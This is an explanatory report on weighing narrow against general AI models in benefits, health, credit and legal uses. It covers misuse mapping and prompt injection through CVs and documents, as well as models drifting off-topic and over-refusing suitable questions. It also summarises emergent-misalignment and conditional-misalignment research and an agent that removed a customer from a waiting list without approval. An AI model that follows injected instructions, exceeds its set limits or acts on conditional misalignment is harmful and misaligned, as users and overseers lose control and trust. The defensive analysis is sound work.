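The philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends black-box systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and were right to do so because it did work. He thinks medicine should require careful evidence of accuracy for a specific use and not insist on an explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence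 in Health Care* that current methods cannot reliably explain decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation protects patients better.

Interpretable models do not necessarily make people better at catching errors either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were not experts, and a credit officer who uses the same scorecard every day might do better.

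London's argument also applies to general models. A hospital can test a general model on thousands of its own cases, count the dangerous errors and keep monitoring the results, without knowing anything about the model's weights. But a supplier can change a hosted model overnight, whereas a drug's composition is fixed. The evidence also covers only the task the hospital tested, so a test on referral letters provides no evidence about the model's advice on drug doses.

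Behavioural tests can show an auditor that a method works on average and for each large group, but they do not give the applicant with 165 points a reason for the decision, which is that applicant's legal right. An explanation matters less for a woman whose mammogram a network has marked as suspicious, because a biopsy will soon show whether the network was right.

For cases where people disagree about this, Rudin makes the milder proposal that anyone who introduces a black box should report how accurate the best interpretable model is on the same task. A bank can do this with little extra work by fitting a scorecard to the past loans it used to train its boosted trees, then testing both models on the same later loans. If the trees would prevent only a few more defaults a year than the scorecard, the bank has little reason to accept estimated explanations in place of exact ones. If they would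 prevent hundreds more, or let the bank lend safely to people the scorecard refuses, the bank has a real choice to make and can use the test results to defend its decision.

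## Working out what each model can be misused to do

Validation measures how well a model does its intended job. An organization also needs to know what else people could make the system do, which is the last term in the formula for expected harm. A general model has more possible uses than a narrow one, but the worst outcome often depends less on the model than on what the organization connects it to.

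### Four questions about any system

An organization can work out how a system could be misused by asking who can give it input, what it can output, what data and tools it can reach, and what it is allowed to do unattended. The table lists the answers for two invented systems at a council that pays benefits.

| | Eligibility classifier (narrow model) | Benefits chatbot (restricted general model) |
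|---|---|---|
| Who can supply input | Claimants, and the caseworkers whose past decisions trained it | Anyone with the web address, and anyone who wrote a document it reads |
| Possible outputs | "Eligible" or "needs review" | Any text, under the council's name |
| Data and tools it can reach | The claim it is scoring and the payment queue | Public web pages, claimants' files and the form for changing bank details |
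| What it may do unattended | Release payment on "eligible" claims | Answer questions and change bank details |

For each person in the first row, the council then writes down the worst that could happen if the system did exactly what that person wanted. A claimant who could steer the classifier would get a false claim paid without anyone reading it. A stranger who could steer the chatbot could divert another person's benefit to a different bank account.

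The council can reduce both risks without changing either model. It can cap the payments the classifier releases and have a caseworker phone the claimant before any change of bank details. The chatbot could still discuss any subject, but it could no longer move money.

The council's own staff could also misuse the chatbot. Unlike the classifier, it collects conversations in which people say things they would not write on a form, and a manager might want to search these for signs of fraud.

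### Off-topic requests, hostile instructions and leaks

The mildest misuse of a general model is asking it to do another job. A student who gets the council's benefits chatbot to write an essay costs the council a few pence, but the UK government guidance *AI Insights* warns that attackers can run up the bill on purpose. Off-topic advice can be more serious. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only explain how a clinical research platform works. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a correct answer could break professional or regulatory rules.

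A more dangerous problem is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only process. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. If recruitment software asks a language model to score CVs, a candidate can influence the score by putting an instruction to the model in the CV.

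Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers learned to fix by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the organization's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix. He advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection, and to consider whether a language model is the wrong tool if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

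Limiting the output does not solve the problem either. The recruitment software returns only a score, but a candidate can still raise it. A narrow model trained on past CVs can also give a bad candidate a high score, but a candidate cannot raise that score by giving the model instructions, because it cannot follow them.

Limiting what the system can do after it has read something untrustworthy does help. David C recommends a rule that two software developers worked out: when a model processes information from someone, it should have no more access than that person has. Under this rule, the benefits chatbot should not be able to open a claimant's file while it is reading a letter from the claimant's landlord. The council could have the model extract only the monthly rent, and have conventional software check that the result is a plausible number and compare it with the file.

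The same rule limits leaks. A general model connected to a database may reveal its contents to someone with no right to see them. If the conventional login system lets the chatbot open only the current user's file, the chatbot can't show another claimant's file, however the question is worded. Instructing the chatbot to keep other files confidential protects them much less. *AI Insights* warns that internal systems are exposed as well as public ones, and that safeguards rarely carry over fully from one model version to the next.

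An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. In the pilot of *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within set limits while pursuing a goal, models broke the limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

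*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from other countries, advises against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. For repetitive tasks, it also suggests considering alternatives that may carry less risk than an agent, such as no longer doing tasks that have little value.

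### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand city rules, as part of an online service called MyCity. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) announced it as the first citywide chatbot of its kind. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses.

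In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's chatbot for business owners. It said that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. It also told landlords that they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law forbids except in rare cases.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the answer was again yes. A city spokesperson told Engadget that the tool had already given thousands of people accurate answers (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*).

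The city later improved some answers and appears to have narrowed the questions the chatbot would accept. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

The reporters got the unlawful advice without tricking the chatbot. They asked about the subject it was built for, so a filter that blocked every off-topic question would not have prevented it. On the map, the problem is in the row for outputs, because the system could make any claim about the law in the city's name. The warning did not limit what the chatbot could claim. It also did not protect a waiter whose employer followed the advice about tips, since the waiter would probably never have seen the chatbot.

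Newer models would probably get these particular questions right. The city could also have limited the tool to showing passages copied from its official pages, with links. It could still have shown the wrong passage, but it couldn't have produced a made-up rule.

### Do instructions make a general model narrow?

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models stick to one job. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, such as one for bank customers and one that schedules medical appointments. The instructions listed what each assistant should and should not do, and gave it a standard reply for unsuitable requests. The researchers then gave each assistant 50 suitable questions in English and 3,351 factual exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also tested versions of the exam questions reworded to look relevant to the assistant's job.

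The table shows how often some of the models accepted each kind of question, calculated from the refusal rates in the study.

| Model | Suitable questions | Off-topic questions | Disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 2% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 92% | 22% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 0% | 24% |
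| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 1% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 30% | 96% |

Qwen-3 would have passed a test that used only plain off-topic questions, yet it accepted most of the disguised ones. Mistral accepted fewer of those, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. A single failure could also lead to others. After Llama-3.3, acting as a personnel assistant, accepted one disguised question, its refusal rate for further disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%.

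Lei and colleagues tried adding one of two short texts after each question. The first referred the model back to its original instructions. It reduced Llama-3.3's acceptance of disguised questions from 96% to 15% and barely reduced its acceptance of suitable ones. But it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, reject 43% of suitable questions, up from 3%. The second text asked the model to restate the question in its simplest form before answering. It reduced GPT-5's acceptance of disguised questions from 37% to 25%.

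The exam questions were harmless, so these figures measure how well the models can be kept on topic, not how dangerous they are. The models also date from 2025, and the two best already refused at least 95% of the off-topic questions. That makes them effectively narrow for a student who wants help with an essay, but it is less reassuring against someone determined to get past the restriction. If a model accepts 1% of disguised requests and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas a classifier that can only output one of two labels can't answer an exam question however often someone asks.

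An organization can put a separate filter in front of the model to reject unsuitable requests, as GOV.UK Chat does. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes one that learns only from examples of suitable requests. The paper warns that such a filter may wrongly reject some groups of users more than others. A benefits office would need to check whether this happens to claimants who write in a second language, since a rejection could leave them without help.

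### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Further training on one job can make a general model harmful in other areas, even if the aim is to restrict it more thoroughly than instructions would. When Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

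Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on correct ones. A version trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money.

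Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obvious nonsense. This matters to an organization that trains a model on its old correspondence, because a reviewer is more likely to miss subtle errors. But the wrong answers in these experiments were deliberate. Training on ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

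To look for a cause, the OpenAI team compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found that a pattern associated with toxic characters had become stronger. Artificially strengthening this pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the trained models suppressed them. This suggests that training on bad advice leads the model to adopt a kind of character it had already learned from its original data. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause an open question. Other researchers think the model infers an intention from the examples, or that the effect arises from the training process itself.

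Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that such repairs can hide the problem. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed the setting of the "I feel bored" question from a road trip to a fishing trip.

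Training on good examples after the bad ones had the same weakness. Even after 10,000 good examples, a model trained on insecure code could still misbehave when a request resembled a coding task. A third remedy, inoculation, adds text to the training examples to present the bad behaviour as requested or allowed, so that the model does not learn to behave that way by default. Similar text could still trigger some misalignment after this training. A variant in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reduced the misalignment rate outside the trained subject from 41% to 17%.

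The effect may also be less stable than the early experiments implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct a model immediately, but the difference in length between good and bad answers explained much of this. The effect is hard to measure, too. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models could misbehave at nearly the same overall rate but in very different ways.

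An organization that trains a general model further should therefore check the training examples first and test the model on unrelated subjects afterwards. Some of these test questions should use the format of the training examples, because the fish experiment suggests that a standard test could miss the fault. A narrow model trained on the same bad decisions would repeat them, which may itself be serious, but it could not start giving advice on how to make money.

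### Attacks on narrow models

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list attacks on AI for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They include misuse as a category only for generative AI, the class that includes general models. But most of the other categories also apply to narrow models, which they call predictive AI. For example, an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained only on patients with one disease, this would reveal the person's diagnosis.

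Someone can also alter an input so that the model misreads it. Researchers have caused image models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The council's classifier could be fooled in the same way if it reads scanned payslips, and because "eligible" claims go straight to payment, nobody would look at the scan. The attacker only needs the classifier to give the wrong one of its two normal outputs.

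Poisoned training data works more slowly. Suppose the council retrains its classifier every year and treats each paid claim as correct unless someone has found a fault. If a group gets a few false claims through this year, next year's model will be trained on examples that make similar claims look genuine. The council can limit the damage by training only on claims that a caseworker has verified.

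### Gaming a score and reusing it

Applicants can also affect a score without touching the software. In the scorecard example, a customer gained points by paying down her credit cards. She becomes a safer borrower if she pays with her savings. But if she borrows the money from a lender that does not report to credit agencies, her score rises by the same amount while her total debt stays the same. Once enough people do this, low card balances become a poorer sign of a safe borrower, and the score becomes less accurate for everyone.

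Publishing a scorecard helps honest applicants challenge mistakes, but it also helps dishonest ones game the system. Secrecy is a weak defence, since people compare results and advisers sell tips. It is better to use factors that are hard to fake and to check some cases regardless of their scores. If the council reviews 400 randomly chosen "eligible" claims each quarter and the number with serious errors rises from 12 to 32, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. The council should investigate, and gaming is one possible cause.

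The organization that deploys the model may itself misuse the score. Suppose 70% of the claims marked "needs review" turn out to be correct. This may be tolerable when the label only delays a payment by a few days. But if the housing department starts rejecting tenants who have the label, most of the people it rejects will have made correct claims, and the error will deny them a home.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that the developers of COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, had intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. Judges were also using it in sentencing. The court allowed this, provided that judges did not base a sentence on the score alone and received written warnings about its limits. An organization can prevent unplanned reuse by deleting scores after the decision they were made for, and by requiring a new test before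 anyone uses scores for a different kind of decision.

### A narrow model that designed toxic molecules

A narrow model built for drug discovery can be dangerous. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, used their own software to design toxic molecules after the organizers of an arms control conference asked how others could misuse the company's technology. Within hours, the software had generated 40,000 molecules, including an extremely lethal nerve agent and others that appeared even more toxic.

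The researchers used a computer to predict toxicity and made none of these molecules. Someone would still have to produce one to use it as a weapon, although the researchers pointed out that companies offering to synthesize chemicals faced few checks.

This molecule generator could produce only molecules, but they included some of the most dangerous substances known. An organization therefore has to list the kinds of output a model can produce and then ask what the worst example of each would be. The worst output of a mammography model is a wrong score for one patient, while the worst output of a molecule generator could help to kill many people who have nothing to do with its intended use.

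Instructions or an output filter would not have stopped the researchers either, because they controlled the software. They recommended that developers offer such models through a managed online service instead of distributing the software freely, and they proposed a hotline for reporting misuse.

### When limits matter more than breadth

Access limits usually matter most when strangers supply the input and the system can reach private data or tools. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask the benefits chatbot for something off-topic, the model complies with 5% of the requests, and each does 1 unit of harm. That comes to 50 units. Suppose there is also a 1-in-500 chance each month that someone extracts all 10,000 claimants' files, at 5 units of harm per file. The expected harm from this is 100 units. (All these figures are invented.)

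A better model that complied with only 1% of off-topic requests would save 40 units. Limiting each session to one claimant's file would save almost all of the 100, because a successful attack would expose one file instead of 10,000. The council should limit sessions first, which it can do without improving the model.

Output limits matter most when people or software act on the result without checking it. They would have helped MyCity more than a stricter filter on questions. They work best when even the worst permitted output does little harm, so a two-label classifier is safer sorting a queue than releasing payments. Similarly, the American bank regulator gives the example of a simple agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced drafting tool.

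Breadth matters more when the organization cannot enforce such limits. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the instructions and filters around it and use whatever abilities remain. If the task itself is harmless, an organization that plans to give a model to thousands of outside users therefore has good reason to prefer a narrow one, or to use the general model only to train a smaller one for that task. A council that keeps its chatbot on its own servers has more control, and can make the system much safer by removing the form for changing bank details.

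## Combining a narrow model with a general one

An organization that has tested both kinds of model can sometimes split a job between them. For example, a general model can read a landlord's letter, and a fixed rule can then calculate the tenant's benefit from the figures in it. There are four main ways to divide the work.

| Arrangement | Flow | Benefit | New way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract, then decide | A general model copies facts from text into fixed fields, and a narrow model or rule decides from those fields | The organization can use free text and still inspect the rule | A wrong field leads to a wrong decision that looks normal |
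| Second look | A narrow model scores every case, and a general model gathers evidence on the uncertain ones | Fewer false alarms, with few cases reaching the general model | The general model cancels a correct alert |
| Explain | A narrow model or rule decides, and a general model writes the letter | People get reasons in plain language | The letter gives a reason that played no part |
| Train a smaller model | A general model labels examples, developers train a narrow model on them, and only the narrow model goes into use | Experts label fewer cases, and users cannot reach the general model | The narrow model learns the general model's mistakes |

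Combining a narrow model with a general one preserves the narrow model's safety only if the general model cannot alter the decision unnoticed. The narrow model's test results are valid only if its inputs are correct and nothing changes its output afterwards, so they don't apply to the combined system if the general model can change either undetected.

### Extracting facts for a rule

Germany's central bank lends to other banks against securities such as bonds, and has to check that each security qualifies as collateral. The terms are in prospectuses that can be hundreds of pages long, some in a mixture of German and English. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) tested two open-weight general models on this job. For a simple criterion such as the currency, the model returns the value, the original wording and a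 quotation from the prospectus, then judges whether the value meets the criterion. Conventional code combines these judgements with data the bank already holds, and accepts a security only if it meets all six criteria.

With the better general model, 91% of the securities that the system accepted were eligible, and it accepted 82% of the eligible ones. The corresponding figures were 70% and 76% for an earlier system built on a narrow model that marked relevant words in the text. About 71% of the annotated test documents were eligible, so the bank could have matched the earlier system's 70% by accepting everything. But the narrow model was the best at checking the currency, the principal amount and the type of security. The general models were better at long clauses about repayment and interest, so the bank might do best to use each model for the fields it handles well.

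The general model makes part of the decision alongside the code, because it also interprets what it extracts. Hamotskyi and colleagues point out that the result for a criterion can be right for the wrong reason. If the model picks the wrong amount from the prospectus, the security still passes as long as that amount is fixed. A reviewer can quickly catch this error by checking the quotation.

The general model can make consistent errors if it also applies the rules, though this may seem simpler. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this approach on rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly decided 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. It got the other seven wrong every time in ten runs of each. All seven errors rejected someone who qualified. More detailed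 instructions reduced the wrongful rejections to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

By April, the model answered most of the failed cases correctly, under the same name and with no announced change of version. An organization that had validated it in March was therefore using a model that behaved differently a month later. The change happened to be an improvement. A rule engine, by contrast, gives the same answers until someone edits the rules.

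Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which makes such an engine. The engine's perfect score on their benchmark mainly shows that the software follows the rules it was given. Stronger evidence comes from LegalBench, an independent legal test, where the engine did significantly better than three general models on 949 cases. But a general model helps write the engine's rules from the legislation, so experts have to check the rules before anyone relies on them.

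### How extraction errors add up

Suppose a benefits office uses a general model to extract five fields from each letter: rent, income, savings, household size and moving date. If the model gets each field right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in about 86% of letters (0.97^5). In the other 14%, the rule receives at least one wrong field.

| Accuracy on each field | Cases with an error, 5 fields | 10 fields | 20 fields |
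|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 99.8% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

In practice the errors may cluster in badly scanned letters. If every error fell in the same few letters, only 3% of cases would be affected, compared with 15% if no letter had more than one error. Some errors also don't change the decision, such as a slightly wrong rent for a tenant whose benefit is capped. If one in five affected cases is decided wrongly, 28 in every 1,000 claimants would still get a wrong decision.

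The office has to test the whole process, from letter to decision, because testing the rule on fields that staff had typed in correctly would miss these errors. It can also make the software reject any field whose quoted wording does not appear in the letter, and it can show claimants the five fields before deciding. If these checks caught nine errors in ten, the share of cases with a wrong field would fall from 14% to 1.5%. Claimants will report errors that cost them money more readily than errors in their favor, so staff should also check a sample.

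Fixed fields also limit the damage from prompt injection, which could change a figure such as the rent but nothing outside the five fields.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

A person can take the place of the rule. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a system of this kind that Nevada's employment department hired Google to build for appeals about unemployment benefits. An official called a referee still holds a hearing. The general model then reviews the transcript, the documents and the relevant law, and drafts a ruling that takes effect only if the referee approves it.

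Under the contract, approved in August 2024, the system had to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times in ten. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law or overlooked documents. The department's director said his staff had dealt with both problems. But disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, which was still weeks away in March 2026.

Earlier accounts were much more positive. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) described the system as already in use and quoted an official who said that drafting a decision took two minutes and the referee's check took three to five. Nevada DETR's own award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), claimed that decisions took up to 75% less time. CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported 99.99% accuracy for the department's tool, which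 is hard to reconcile with a launch delayed by poor accuracy.

By 2026 the department expected human review to take 10 to 30 minutes, on top of about five minutes for the draft. A simple appeal can take as little as 10 minutes without the system, so the time savings would have to come from complicated cases.

The referee formally has full authority, but the system is safe only if referees notice wrong drafts. At the contract's minimum accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees caught 80 of those, 20 people would still get the wrong ruling. Referees have attended the hearing, so they are better placed than most reviewers, but a hearing can last five hours, and nobody can reread a transcript that long in five minutes. Errors would also be hard to undo, because a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's, according to *Speed, Accuracy and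 Risk* (2024). The contract's target covers only the drafts' accuracy, so the department also needs to know how many wrong drafts its referees sign.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office gives its general model a smaller role: it summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages, and makes no recommendation. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials given the summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript, a reduction of 32%. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool.

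That finding is less reassuring because specialists had read every summary before the pilot and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not test what happens when an official receives a bad one. The summaries also had no references to the transcript, which made them slower to check.

*Asylum* (Norris, 2026) is a Home Office minister's written answer to a question in Parliament about how the department keeps faulty summaries away from caseworkers. He said that the tool had gone into use on 27 April 2026, that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, and that there are regular quality checks. He did not mention specialists screening each summary.

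A summary can affect a decision without recommending anything. According to a legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration law website, the Home Office's tools create new text for officials to consider, rather than simply indexing the sources. If a summary leaves out a threat the applicant described, an official who skims the transcript may never consider it. The arrangement therefore depends on officials reading the transcript in full, which is the work the tool is meant to speed up.

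### COMPOSER-LLM

COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, can mark unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate", but it cannot read a doctor's note attributing a patient's fast pulse to alcohol withdrawal. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a general model for uncertain cases.

Every hour, COMPOSER gives each emergency patient a risk score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert whatever the notes contain, and a score below 0.5 triggers nothing. The system calls the general model only for scores in between, which happened about ten times a day. The hospital runs this open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, in its own secure cloud system, so patients' notes stay under the hospital's control.

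At this stage, the general model checks for about 50 signs and symptoms, such as fever or a positive blood culture, rather than making a diagnosis. For each one, software retrieves the five most relevant passages from the patient's notes, and the model outputs yes or no with a short justification. The system queries the model three times and takes the majority answer.

A separate calculator then ranks 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure. It multiplies how common each condition is by the probability of each sign in patients who have it. To use invented figures, suppose sepsis and heart failure are equally common. Among sepsis patients, 60% have a fever and 50% are breathless, while among heart failure patients, 5% have a fever and 90% are breathless. For a patient with both signs, sepsis scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and heart failure scores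 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so sepsis is almost seven times as likely. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the general model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

The researchers tested the system on past patients and then on new ones in May and June 2024.

| | Past patients, COMPOSER alone | Past patients, COMPOSER-LLM | New patients, COMPOSER alone | New patients, COMPOSER-LLM |
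|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

In a unit with 20 patients, false alarms would fall from about 18 a day to 4, with almost no loss of sensitivity. This depended on how the work was divided between the two models, since sensitivity was only 34.4% when the researchers instead asked the general model directly whether uncertain patients had sepsis.

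The true improvement is probably smaller than reported. The system sent an alert if sepsis ranked in the top five, but for patients without sepsis, the researchers counted an alert as false only if sepsis ranked first. They also studied only patients whose COMPOSER score had passed 0.5 at least once, so the sensitivity figures leave out patients with sepsis who never scored that high. The general model cannot help those patients either, because the system never sends it their cases. The researchers hid the alerts from staff during the test on new patients, so the study does not show whether the system would improve patients' outcomes.

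COMPOSER on its own sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 0.6. In the combined system, a patient with a score of 0.7 gets an alert only if the general model finds supporting evidence. The general model can therefore cancel an alert that COMPOSER would have sent, without the nurse ever seeing it. Since sensitivity hardly changed, the system presumably gained about as many correct alerts from scores between 0.5 and 0.6 as it lost this way, but that does not help a patient whose alert was cancelled. A hospital could put cancelled alerts on a low-priority list, with the general model's justifications, for a doctor to review during each shift.

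### Explaining a decision that is already final

A general model should be easiest to contain when it only explains a decision. When a bank refuses a loan to the applicant with 165 points, it can store the refusal and its three reasons before asking the general model for a clear letter in the applicant's own language. The model has no access to the score, so it cannot change the outcome.

The general model can still write a bad letter. If it wrongly adds low income as a reason for the refusal, the applicant may spend a year fixing something that played no part in the decision. If it gets the appeal deadline wrong, a refusal she could have overturned becomes permanent. The bank can insert the reasons, amounts and dates as fixed text, let the model write only the surrounding sentences, and reject any letter that contains other figures.

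*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) suggests a more ambitious check for decisions about public benefits. Experts encode the law in a form that software can query, and the software tests whether the facts and claims behind a decision meet the legal conditions. The paper warns that a mismatch between the encoded version and the law could harm the people whose cases the software checks.

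### Using a general model to train a narrow one

A general model may be safest when it is used only to build a narrow one. A hospital could have a general model label 5,000 old referral letters as "urgent" or "routine", train a narrow model on those labels, and then switch off the general model before anyone outside the project could misuse it.

Distillation trains a smaller model, called the student, to reproduce the probabilities that the general model, called the teacher, gives to each label. These probabilities carry more information than the labels alone. For example, a 55% probability that a letter is urgent shows that it is a borderline case, which the label "urgent" would not.

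The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on distillation recommends starting with 2,000 to 5,000 realistic examples and checking a random 10% of the teacher's answers. It estimates that students typically keep 80% to 95% of the teacher's quality on the task, and advises testing for bias so that the student does not amplify the teacher's flaws. But the students it recommends are mostly small language models, so developers who want a narrow model must instead build one that can output only labels.

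The main danger is that the student learns the teacher's mistakes, which a random check of the labels may not reveal. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 letters are urgent and the teacher mislabels 10 of those. A random check of 500 letters would find one of the 10 on average, and about a third of the time it would find none. If the hospital then tested the student against the teacher's labels, it would measure only how closely the student had copied them. The hospital needs a test set that consultants have labelled, with plenty of urgent letters.

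### Why unwanted abilities are hard to remove

Developers could also try to cut a general model down to one skill. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two obstacles to making models that are both strong and narrow.

A narrow skill may depend on simpler skills that broader training teaches. Michaud and colleagues trained small neural networks to tell whether certain positions in a string of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The hard version of this puzzle involved 16 positions, and none of the 40 networks trained on it alone learned it. When the training also included four easier puzzles, each covering 4 of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks succeeded. The researchers call the puzzle contrived and note that developers can train many useful narrow models, such as those in self-driving cars, without a broad collection of text.

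The other obstacle is that a network does not store each skill in its own place. The researchers trained networks on two hard puzzles, then tried to keep one skill and remove the other by pruning, which means deleting the units that matter least to the wanted skill. The same units often served both skills. Even when the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. Results varied from network to network. Pruning worked better when they first trained the network further on the wanted puzzle, with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer units. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill.

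They also pruned the small language model Llama-3.2-1B to specialize it in predicting Python code. Pruning took less training data than distilling a model of the same size or training one from scratch. But deleting units at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model had no separate set of Python units to keep. The researchers did not test whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities, so the experiment does not show that pruning made it narrow in the way that matters for safety.

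Michaud and colleagues leave open whether general models are large collections of separate skills. If they are, developers should be able to extract one of those skills. If a single general method underlies everything these models do, developers may find it very hard to make a narrow model as strong as a general one.

An organization that buys a "slimmed-down" general model should test it on subjects outside its specialty, as it would test any restricted general model. Replacing the model's text output with a fixed set of labels is a firmer limit, because the model can then output only those labels, even if the network retains other abilities. This limit holds only while the organization controls the model file, since someone who copied the file could attach a new output and retrain the model.

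### Planting errors to test a combination

An organization can test whether the general model in a system could alter a decision unnoticed. It takes 100 past cases and changes what the general model produced, for example by halving an income, dropping a key sentence from a summary, cancelling a correct alert or reversing a draft ruling. Each change should be large enough to alter the decision. The organization then mixes these cases with several hundred unaltered ones, runs them all through the rest of the system, and counts how many changes a check or a member of staff catches. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are altered.

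If 30 of the 100 changes get through, the system's safety depends largely on the general model's accuracy. If none do, the true share that gets through could still be about 3%. That may be good enough for a tool that sorts letters into queues, but an organization using the system for rulings that a court will not reopen should plant more errors before it relies on the result.

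## Buying the system and watching it in use

A supplier can turn a narrow system into a general one after an organization has chosen it and tested it properly. This happened to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders.

### How Tessa changed

Researchers designed Tessa, a rule-based chatbot for preventing eating disorders, to send only prewritten messages. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe how they refined it in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. Tessa also had better evidence behind it than most chatbots. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomized trial in which 700 women at high risk either used the chatbot or stayed on a waiting list.

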